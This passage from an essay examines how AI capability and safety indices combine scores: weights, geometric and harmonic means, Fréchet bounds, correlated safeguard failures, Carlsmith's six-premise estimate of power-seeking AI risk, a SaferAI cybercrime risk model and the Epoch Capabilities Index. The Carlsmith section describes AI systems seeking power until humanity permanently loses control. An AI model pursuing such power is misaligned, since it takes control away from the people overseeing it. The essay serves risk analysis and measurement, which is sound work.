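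Changing the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues worked backwards from the stated importance of each indicator to the weights that would produce it. For both indices in the table, some of those weights would have to be negative, so a country or university would lose points for doing better on those indicators.

AI indices have the same problem with unequal spread. CritPt v2 has 70 physics problems, but Artificial Analysis dropped 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, and counts only the other 40 in its index. If two models both solve the 30 easy problems, but one solves 10 of the hard ones and the other solves 30, they score 57% and 86% on the full set and 25% and 75% on the hard subset. At the same stated weight of 10%, the gap between them is worth 2.9 index points with the full set and 5 with the subset. Dropping the easy problems therefore raises the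 test's influence by three-quarters among models of this kind.

The weight is still needed to predict how the index responds to a change in one component. If a country enrolled more children and nothing else changed, its index would rise at the rate set by the weight of 11%. Enrolment has a large main effect because countries with high enrolment also tend to be rich and healthy. Weights are therefore more useful to an AI company deciding which skill to improve, and main effects to a reader who wants to know why one model ranks above another. Main effects also depend on which models are in the table. A test that separates old models from new ones has a large main effect on a list of 500 models but may have almost none among the top five.

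### Averages that give more weight to weaknesses

A builder who thinks that strengths should not fully make up for weaknesses can change the aggregation rule instead of the weights. The generalised mean covers a whole family of rules in one formula:

score = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + ... + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much compensation the rule allows. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest value in the profile.

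Take a model that scores 70 in each of four equally weighted subjects and another that scores 100, 100, 70 and 10:

| Rule | Even model | Uneven model | Value of a point at 10, relative to a point at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 70 | 70 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 70 | 51.4 | 10 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 70 | 29.8 | 100 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 70 | 10 | only the weakest subject counts |

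The last column shows the exchange rate between the uneven model's worst subject and its best ones. Under the arithmetic mean the rate is always 1, but under the other rules it depends on the model's scores. If the uneven model went from 10 to 20 in its worst subject, its arithmetic mean would rise by 2.5 points and its geometric mean by almost 10.

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that high income could no longer fully offset poor health in a country's score. When Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the 2010 index with an arithmetic mean, the relative influence of health, education and income hardly changed.

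The kind of work a model does sometimes determines the choice of p. Suppose the four scores are success rates, and each job needs only one of the four skills. If the jobs are spread evenly over the skills, both models complete 70% of them, which is the arithmetic mean of their scores. Each skill's weight is then the share of jobs that need it.

Now suppose every job needs all four skills, and success in one is independent of success in the others. The even model completes 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24% of its jobs, and the uneven one 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The geometric mean is the fourth root of this product, so it ranks models in the same order as their success rates on these jobs. The minimum is right when an opponent can choose where to attack. If the four scores measure how well a system resists four types of attack, a well-informed attacker will pick the type with a score of 10.

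### GPT-5's missing memory

The best-known dispute over these rules in AI concerns a proposed measure of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten domains from a leading theory of human intelligence, tests each with tasks like those psychologists give people, and weights each at 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 57%.

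GPT-5's profile in 2025 was very uneven. It scored 100% in mathematics and in reading and writing, 90% in general knowledge and 70% in reasoning, but only 30% in speed and 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and keep them. In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the score still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but they still illustrate the choice of rule well.

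Hendrycks and colleagues write that an artificial mind, like an engine, is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". But their index adds up ten domain scores, so a system with perfect marks in nine domains and no long-term memory would get 90%. They warn that the total could mislead and advise people to report the whole profile alongside it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter total, which averages the generalised mean over exponents from −1 to 1. It starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the current version of the original paper.

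| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati concludes that the arithmetic mean overstates progress, but his own figure of 16% depends heavily on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with a floor of 0.000001. His paper describes scores that run from 0 to 100, but this floor gives 16% only if they run from 0 to 1. On the scale he describes, it would give about 10%.

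Raising the floor to 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale makes it 10,000 times larger. GPT-5 has a zero in one of the ten domains, so its geometric mean is multiplied by the tenth root of 10,000, about 2.5, and rises from 16% to 39%. Its average over the range of exponents rises from 24% to about 36%. GPT-4 has four zeros, so its geometric mean rises about fortyfold, from 0.2% to 9%.

Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. If so, 0.000001 is far too low. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than once in a million attempts, a tester would have to watch it fail about three million times in a row. After 20 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The evidence behind a score of zero is therefore usually compatible with a wide range of floors, and this measure gives very different totals across that range.

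The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. GPT-5 scored 40% in memory retrieval, which covers both fluent recall and avoiding invented facts, and its whole score came from fluency. If Hendrycks and colleagues had made avoiding invented facts a separate domain, GPT-5 would have scored zero in a second domain. Fourati finds the same sensitivity within the reasoning domain, where GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean of the parts.

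As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This evidence is weak because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier test would have matched a different number. He is more convincing when he argues that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends that developers publish the arithmetic mean together with a stricter one.

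A strict mean, such as the geometric mean, can also exaggerate progress. Fourati considers a future model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, to 61%, but by my calculation its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%, making one modest improvement look like a major advance.

How well other strengths can substitute for the missing memory partly determines whether it should be penalized so heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". Their main example is giving a model a huge amount of text to read at once, so that it doesn't need to remember earlier sessions. They consider this inefficient and expect it to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context.

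More recent evidence suggests that external software can largely compensate for a model's weakness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is not one of the tests in the AGI score, and keeping notes during a task is not the same as learning permanently. But the model was the same in both cases, so how much its weakness lowered the score depended on the software, which a fixed rule for combining scores, strict or lenient, can't take into account.

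### Averages, minimums and thresholds in safety

Some safety scores let a strength cancel a weakness as much as capability scores do. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. One test measures how helpful a model is with biology questions that could also serve a weapon maker, and another measures how overconfident it is on difficult exam questions. With equal weights, a model that scored 10 points higher on the biology test and 10 points lower on the overconfidence test would have the same overall score.

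Few people would accept that trade, because being modest about exam answers does nothing to prevent a pandemic. When each of several hazards could cause a disaster by itself, a safety score should depend mostly on the worst of them.

A geometric mean limits how far a strength can cancel a weakness only if higher scores are better. On a scale where lower is safer, a model with hazards of 90 and 10 has a geometric mean of 30, while one with hazards of 50 and 50 has a mean of 50, so the model with one extreme hazard would look safer. The builder should either convert hazards into safety scores by subtracting them from 100 before averaging, or use a power mean with an exponent above 1, which gives large values more influence.

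Taking the minimum score prevents a strength from cancelling a weakness. In the winter 2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, with an A- for sharing information and a D for existential safety, which covers preparations to keep control of extremely powerful AI. OpenAI also got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. If each company's overall grade were its lowest grade in any domain, all three would get a D and the other five companies an F. This would make the shared weakness clear, but it would hide differences such as Anthropic's B and DeepSeek's D for risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the top overall grades barely changed in the July edition, with another C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

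Measurement error also distorts a minimum more than an average. Suppose a company truly deserves 70 on each of ten indicators, and each measurement is typically off by 5 points in either direction. The errors mostly cancel in the average, so it stays close to 70. The lowest score will be about 62 on average, because it's the one with the largest downward error. With four indicators it would be about 65, so a company could look worse simply because someone had measured it on more indicators.

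The two rules also give companies different incentives. Under an average, a company gains most by making the improvements that earn the most points for the least money, and it may never make the expensive ones. Under a minimum, it gains only by improving its weakest area. That is useful if the weakest area is the most dangerous one, but wasteful if the company can do little about it.

A threshold rule is a compromise in which the grader sets a lowest acceptable value for each critical indicator, fails any company or model that falls below one, and averages the scores of the rest. AutomationBench-AA grades single tasks this way, with the guardrails as thresholds and the share of completed objectives as the score. The grader doesn't have to decide how much modesty on an exam would offset a given amount of help with a bioweapon, only how much help is too much. This is still a value judgement,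 but surely an easier one.

Thresholds have drawbacks too. A company just above the line has no reason to improve further, and one just below it may have failed because of a small measurement error. The more thresholds there are, the more likely a sound company is to fail one by mistake. A company with a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten independent checks has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Graders should use thresholds only for the few indicators where a low value would be intolerable, and repeat the test when a result is close to the line.

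Thresholds on single indicators also fail to catch dangerous combinations. The agent with hacking skill, internet access and freedom to act without approval was harmless in every test of a single factor, so it would pass a threshold on each, and its minimum safety score would be a perfect 100. A grader would need a rule about the three factors together to catch it.

A safety index is right to let strong safeguards make up for weak ones when they protect against the same danger, because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose one company has two safeguards that fail 1% and 50% of the time, and another has two that each fail 10% of the time. Then 0.5% of attacks get through at the first company and 1% at the second, provided that an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The first company is safer, even though its safeguards have a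 lower average reliability (74.5% against 90%) and a lower minimum (50% against 90%). Its strong safeguard makes up for its weak one more fully than an average would allow.

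## Combining uncertain factors when their dependence is unknown

When safeguards fail on the same attacks, more attacks can get through even if each safeguard is as reliable as before. If every attack that beat the strong safeguard also beat the weak one, the company with one strong and one weak safeguard would let through 1% of attacks instead of 0.5%. The same kind of overlap would raise the figure from 1% to 10% for the company whose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time.

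### Separate probabilities and joint ones

A joint probability is the probability that several things all happen. For two events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), and one can multiply the separate probabilities to get the probability of both. Otherwise, one needs to know how often B happens when A does, which separate tests of A and B don't measure.

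The separate probabilities do set limits, though. They go back to the logician George Boole and carry the name of the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them explicitly in the 1930s. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the Fréchet bounds are:

max(0, p₁ + ... + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all of them) ≤ min(p₁, ..., pₙ)

max(p₁, ..., pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + ... + pₙ)

Suppose an AI company has five safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if all five miss it. The company also faces five hazards, each of which has a 10% chance of occurring this year and would be a disaster on its own.

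| How the five events overlap | All five safeguards fail | At least one hazard occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 50% |
| As often as chance would have it (independence) | 0.001% | 41% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Each of the five safeguards misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks. If they all miss the same 100, 10% of attacks succeed, and if no attack is missed by all five, none succeed. Without information about the overlap, the company knows only that the success rate is between 0 and 10%. The usual estimate of 0.001% is very close to the optimistic end of that range.

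Overlap raises the chance that all safeguards fail at once, but it lowers the chance that at least one hazard occurs in a given year, because the hazards are concentrated in fewer years. A cautious analyst therefore has to assume that safeguards fail together and hazards occur separately, rather than assuming a high correlation for both.

Knowing how each pair of factors behaves does not determine how all of them behave together. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and every pair fails together 1% of the time, the rate expected if they were independent, all three could still fail together anywhere from 0 to 1% of the time.

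A weak correlation can also greatly raise the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose one attack in 100 uses a trick that defeats all five safeguards, and that they are otherwise independent. Each still misses 10% of attacks overall, and the correlation between the failures of any two is only about 0.09. But all five now fail together on about 1% of attacks, a thousand times the rate if they were fully independent.

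The obvious remedy is to test the five safeguards together. To support a claim of 0.001% with 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 300,000 attacks without a success, so a company that states such a figure has almost certainly multiplied the safeguards' separate failure rates instead. But just 1,000 attacks without a success would lower the upper limit from 10% to about 0.3%, a big improvement for modest effort. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and testers who haven't thought of the trick won't include it.

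Before 2008, credit rating agencies misjudged how strongly defaults on home loans depended on one another. Banks pooled the loans, divided the income from each pool into slices, and often pooled the slices again into securities called collateralised debt obligations. Holders of the top slice lost money only if a great many loans defaulted, much as an attacker succeeds only if all the safeguards fail. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's estimated that obligations with its best rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate.

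The agencies had assumed some dependence, but they relied on records from decades in which house prices never fell across the whole United States at once. When prices did fall nationwide, borrowers in distant states stopped paying at the same time. Lenders had also made worse loans than their paperwork suggested, and it is hard to say how much of the gap each error explains.

### Errors that an average does not remove

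Dependence also affects the error in an average. Take an index that averages nine test scores, each typically off by 3 points. If the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard error of an average of n scores, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is

standard error = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where σ is the error in one score. With no correlation the nine errors partly cancel and the average is typically off by 1.0 point. At a correlation of 0.5 it is off by 2.2 points, and at a correlation of 1 by 3, so the other eight tests have added nothing.

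Adding more tests does little to reduce this error. At a correlation of 0.5, going from nine tests to 900 reduces it only from 2.2 to 2.1. The remaining error comes from whatever the tests have in common. In AI, that could be a grading model that gives long answers higher scores, a time limit that cuts off slow reasoning, or training data that contained the questions from several benchmarks.

Errors shared across tests can make a ranking unreliable if they affect models differently. If two models are 4 points apart and one model's errors are unrelated to the other's, the gap is 2.8 times its standard error when each model's errors are uncorrelated across tests, but only 1.3 times when the correlation is 0.5. The lead would look solid in the first case but could easily be luck in the second. A grader that is too strict with every model lowers both scores and leaves the gap unchanged. Leaked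 questions are worse because they help only the model that trained on them.

### Multiplying uncertain estimates

Multiplying factors causes a different problem, as an example from astronomy shows. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. People usually estimate how many civilisations there should be by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of those planets with life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor.

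Sandberg and colleagues give a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at a given star. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives a probability of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws.

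Both calculations give the same mean for the product, one in a billion, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But a few draws with high values in most factors pull the mean up, and in half of all draws the expected number of civilisations is below about nine. Using best guesses therefore gives the right average number of civilisations, but the resulting probability that there are none is wrong by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

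Independence between the factors matters here too. Suppose the nine factors were all equally uncertain but always had the same value, perhaps because they all depended on one unknown fact about chemistry. Correlation between uncertain factors makes both extremes more likely, so the mean would rise about fiftyfold, to 51 in a billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy would also rise, to about 28%.

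Sandberg and colleagues also took published estimates of each factor and recombined them at random. The resulting number of civilisations has a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, with a 30% chance of being below one. Recombining can pair one author's optimistic estimate about planets with another's pessimistic estimate about life, so it treats the factors as independent even if authors tend to be optimistic or pessimistic about every factor.

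### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind in AI safety is an estimate of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the probability that AI systems with aims their makers did not intend will cause such a catastrophe by 2070. He splits the event into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

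| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Building them with the right aims is much harder than building ones with the wrong aims that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
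| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He acknowledges that low and high values for the premises give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

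Critics object that long chains bias the total downwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities as high as 97%, so they make their estimate for every stage a little too low. When they reach the fifth stage, they also tend to forget how different the world must be if the first four have happened. And they leave out routes to the same outcome that bypass one of the stages. Either 80% or 95% can look reasonable for a single premise, but over six premises the total is 26% with the first figure and 74% with the second.

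Carlsmith's probabilities are each conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is correct however strongly the events depend on one another. A critic who thinks the total is too low should be able to point to a premise whose probability is too low or a route that the chain leaves out. Carlsmith also repeated the estimate with only three premises and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

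A chain can just as easily exaggerate the risk. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, has argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs five things, each independent and 90% likely, the chance of disaster is 41%, as with the five hazards. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests that Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism for this reason, but does not favour replacing it with a model that leans the other way, which seems right. An analyst can test for the bias by breaking the problem down both ways and checking whether the two estimates agree.

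Conditional premises account for dependence between events, but an analyst's errors can also depend on each other. Suppose Carlsmith gave equal probability to two views of AI, a pessimistic one in which each of the six premises has a probability of 95% and an optimistic one in which each has 40%. The average for each premise is 67.5%, and multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 9.5%. But the pessimistic view implies a 74% risk and the optimistic one 0.4%, so the true average is 37%. Carlsmith notes that drawing the premises from distributions narrows his range a little but misses certain correlations.

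*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, applies the method of the Fermi paper to Carlsmith's model. It replaces single values with distributions and reports a best estimate of about 1.6%, though Bates preferred to stress that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

Most of the plausible values are low, as one would expect from a product of uncertain factors. This is useful to know because research that showed whether the real risk was high or low would then be very valuable. The 1.6% is harder to defend as the probability of a catastrophe. It is a geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to high values than an ordinary average does. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.2%, the probability of a catastrophe is 10.1%, but the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 2.2%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one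 reader asked what such a mean over possible worlds would represent. Another thought it was a good default for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people, with exceptions, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had disagreed.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the Fermi paper because it covers a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance that a galaxy has no other civilizations depends on the whole distribution. There is only one Earth, so the chance of a catastrophe here is the mean, and replacing best guesses with independent distributions around the same means leaves it unchanged. If there are routes to catastrophe outside the six premises, every simulated total omits them, and using distributions doesn't correct that.

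Dependence causes the same problem in models where disaster requires several layers of protection to fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses one such model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should put the probability of disaster higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. With four layers that each have an even chance of failing, multiplication gives 6%, but the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 0 to 50%. An analyst who can't narrow that range could report it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, similarly reminds policymakers that they can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

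### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

The organisation SaferAI has built one of the most detailed quantitative models of AI risk so far. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors. For ransomware attacks on small companies, with negligible help from AI, the figures are:

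10 criminal groups × 200 attacks a year each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million damage = $102 million a year

The 6.4% is a product of factors for the steps in an attack, such as gaining access, moving through the network and encrypting the files. As a check, the team scaled up the model's implied ransom payments to cover all similar criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with a reported worldwide total of $813 million for 2024. The overall size is therefore plausible, but the estimate could also pass this check if some factors were too high and others too low, because the errors could cancel out.

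The team doesn't need the four factors to be independent. Total damage always equals the number of groups, times the average number of attacks per group, times the share of attacks that succeed, times the average damage per success, as long as each average covers the right cases. The estimate could still be wrong because the figures come from different populations. Some of the damage data, for example, come from a survey that asked companies about their most significant attack, which the team acknowledges may push the costs up.

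If each of the four estimates is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the total is typically off by a factor of 4, which would put it between about $26 million and $410 million. If the same misjudgement affects all four estimates in the same direction, the total is typically off by a factor of 16, and the range widens to between about $6 million and $1.6 billion.

The team handled this sensibly by using one expert's estimates for every factor in each simulated total, so a pessimist's numbers stay together. For the steps of an attack, experts estimated the chance of success given success in the previous step. The estimates also depend on how well an AI system does on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, which captures some of the tendency for an AI that is good at one step to be good at others. However, when any one of several techniques would work,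 the model treats them as independent. It also counts each step as a complete success or failure, so in the model a clumsy break-in that alerts the victim does not make later steps harder. The team's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), advises modellers to avoid adding steps whose outcomes would send the attack down different paths. This keeps the estimation manageable but leaves out some real dependence.

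Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor at each of five levels of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons and estimated again. One expert apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave a number a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

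For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In places, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did.

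With the best AI of October 2025, estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. An AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks raised it considerably further. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. In the two scenarios where the estimate fell, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall was an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper tail of a factor lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same.

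The human estimates had such a long upper tail that damage was below the mean, or "expected", figure in at least three-quarters of the simulations. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI in their "current" setting is also now more than a year old. The comparison between human and simulated experts should make readers especially careful with the eight scenarios that only a language model estimated. The structure is more valuable than the totals, because someone who disagrees with one factor can replace it and see how the total changes.

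### Calculated confidence in safety arguments

Engineers in fields such as aviation and oil drilling often have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. Since a safety case consists of many claims, one could assign a confidence level to each and use these to calculate the confidence in the conclusion.

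In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed a few inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine techniques, they found a case where the results did not. Of the other three, two came without an example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that didn't suit the test.

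In one example, the argument for a system's safety rests on having eliminated known hazards. The original inputs include 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, and they give 89% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the result fell only to 86%. According to this method, someone who was almost sure that the list had gaps would still be fairly sure that the system was safe.

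Another method let favorable evidence about most hazards outweigh strong evidence that one remained. With 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, it gave the safety claim a score of 0.80. When the evidence showed that one hazard was very probably still present, the score fell only to 0.77, and the argument still passed. But describing 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, with the same system and evidence, lowered the score to 0.08.

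A further example shows how separate figures for frequency and severity can hide their combined effect. Two systems each have four ways to fail, with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. In the good system the most severe failure is among the rarest, at one in a billion, while in the bad system it is the most common, at one in a thousand. Expected harm, the sum of each frequency times its severity, is about 1 for the good system (the paper prints 10) and 1,000,000 for the bad one. The method under test rated the two systems the same because it summarised frequency and severity separately before combining them.

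Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a newer method and argue that it escapes these problems. They choose the formula for each step according to how its claims support the conclusion. With confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three claims, the results vary widely:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
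| All must be true, dependence unknown (Fréchet lower bound) | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | 0.61 |
| All must be true, each building on the last | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 0.85 |
| Each removes doubts about the same thing, with complete overlap | 0.90 |
| Each removes doubts about the same thing, independently | 0.997 |

For the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so 85% confidence gives a total of 76.5%, and a nearly worthless list gives a total near zero. They also calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound, and reviewers would surely reject an argument that left a hazard unaddressed.

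This is a good answer to the examples, but it leaves much of the work to the reviewers. The analyst must also choose a row of the table, and that choice can affect the result more than the evidence does. Raising all three confidences to 0.95 would lift the Fréchet bound from 0.55 to 0.85, still far below the 0.997 that the most favourable formula gives for the original evidence. That formula assumes independent doubts, which is rarely justified when the evidence comes from one team using one set of tools.

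Bloomfield and Rushby rework a safety case by Barrett and colleagues, in which a company promises to take a dangerous AI function offline within a week. The company must detect a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), update its safety case (81%) and then remove the system (56%). If these were unconditional probabilities, the Fréchet bounds would put the probability that all three steps succeed anywhere from 0 to 48%. But each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the product of 22% is exact, provided that the people who gave the figures thought of them that way.

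Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that better formulas can't supply. They proposed checking whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, whether the figure stays the same when the argument is reworded without altering its meaning, and whether systems with low calculated confidence later have more accidents. The closest evidence they found was an experiment in which 31 students judged the same argument more than once, and each student's judgements differed by up to about one step on a five-point scale.

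## Inferring one general ability from many benchmarks

Capability indices are easier to check against evidence than safety arguments are, because new test results keep coming out. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) infers a model's ability using item response theory, a set of statistical methods that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

### Ability, difficulty and slope

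Item response theory puts test-takers and test questions on one scale. Each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a right answer. Chess ratings work much the same way, with an opponent in place of the question. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as one question and uses a model's average score on it, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

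Epoch AI uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. As ability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and the slope sets how steep the curve is.

The documentation compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

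| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models close to its own difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it stops being informative sooner. As ECI rises from 170 to 180, the expected score on ARC-AGI rises only from 99.4% to 99.9%, a difference that a few badly written questions could hide. The expected score on WeirdML rises from 88% to 94%.

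Very high and very low scores therefore provide little information about ability, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easier one, and a new model scores 50% on the harder one. We can't compare these results until a third model takes both tests. Say it scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. By the formula, the third model is 10 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the harder one's. The harder benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, and the new model is 20 points more able than the old one.

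An error in the linking model's score changes the comparison between the other two models. If the linking model had seen some of the easier questions in training and would otherwise have scored 50%, the true gap between the old and new models would be 10 points instead of 20.

In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one bad result distorts the estimates less. But the data are still sparse. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. A test of human ability, by contrast, may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

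### What the 90% interval covers

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together with a Bayesian model. It starts by treating a very wide range of abilities and difficulties as equally likely, then finds which combinations could plausibly have produced the observed scores. It gives each benchmark its own noise level and does not use release dates, developers or computing power. This produces a range of plausible abilities for each AI model. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the AI model's ECI, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of values.

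The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Epoch AI therefore shifts and stretches each plausible solution so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. These two ECI values have no uncertainty because they are set by definition.

Uncertainty about the anchor models' abilities carries over into the other models' intervals. If one plausible solution puts the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 1.0 and 2.0 on the original scale and a newer model at 2.6, the newer model gets an ECI of 162. If another lowers GPT-5 to 1.9 and changes nothing else, the newer model's ECI rises to 165.6.

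Intervals therefore tend to be wider for models far from the anchors. The data behind Epoch AI's September 2026 trend also include 90% intervals, but that analysis measured uncertainty with 500 refits to resampled results instead of the Bayesian model. Those intervals are 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 6.4 for Claude Fable 5, and 39 for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, a small model from 2023.

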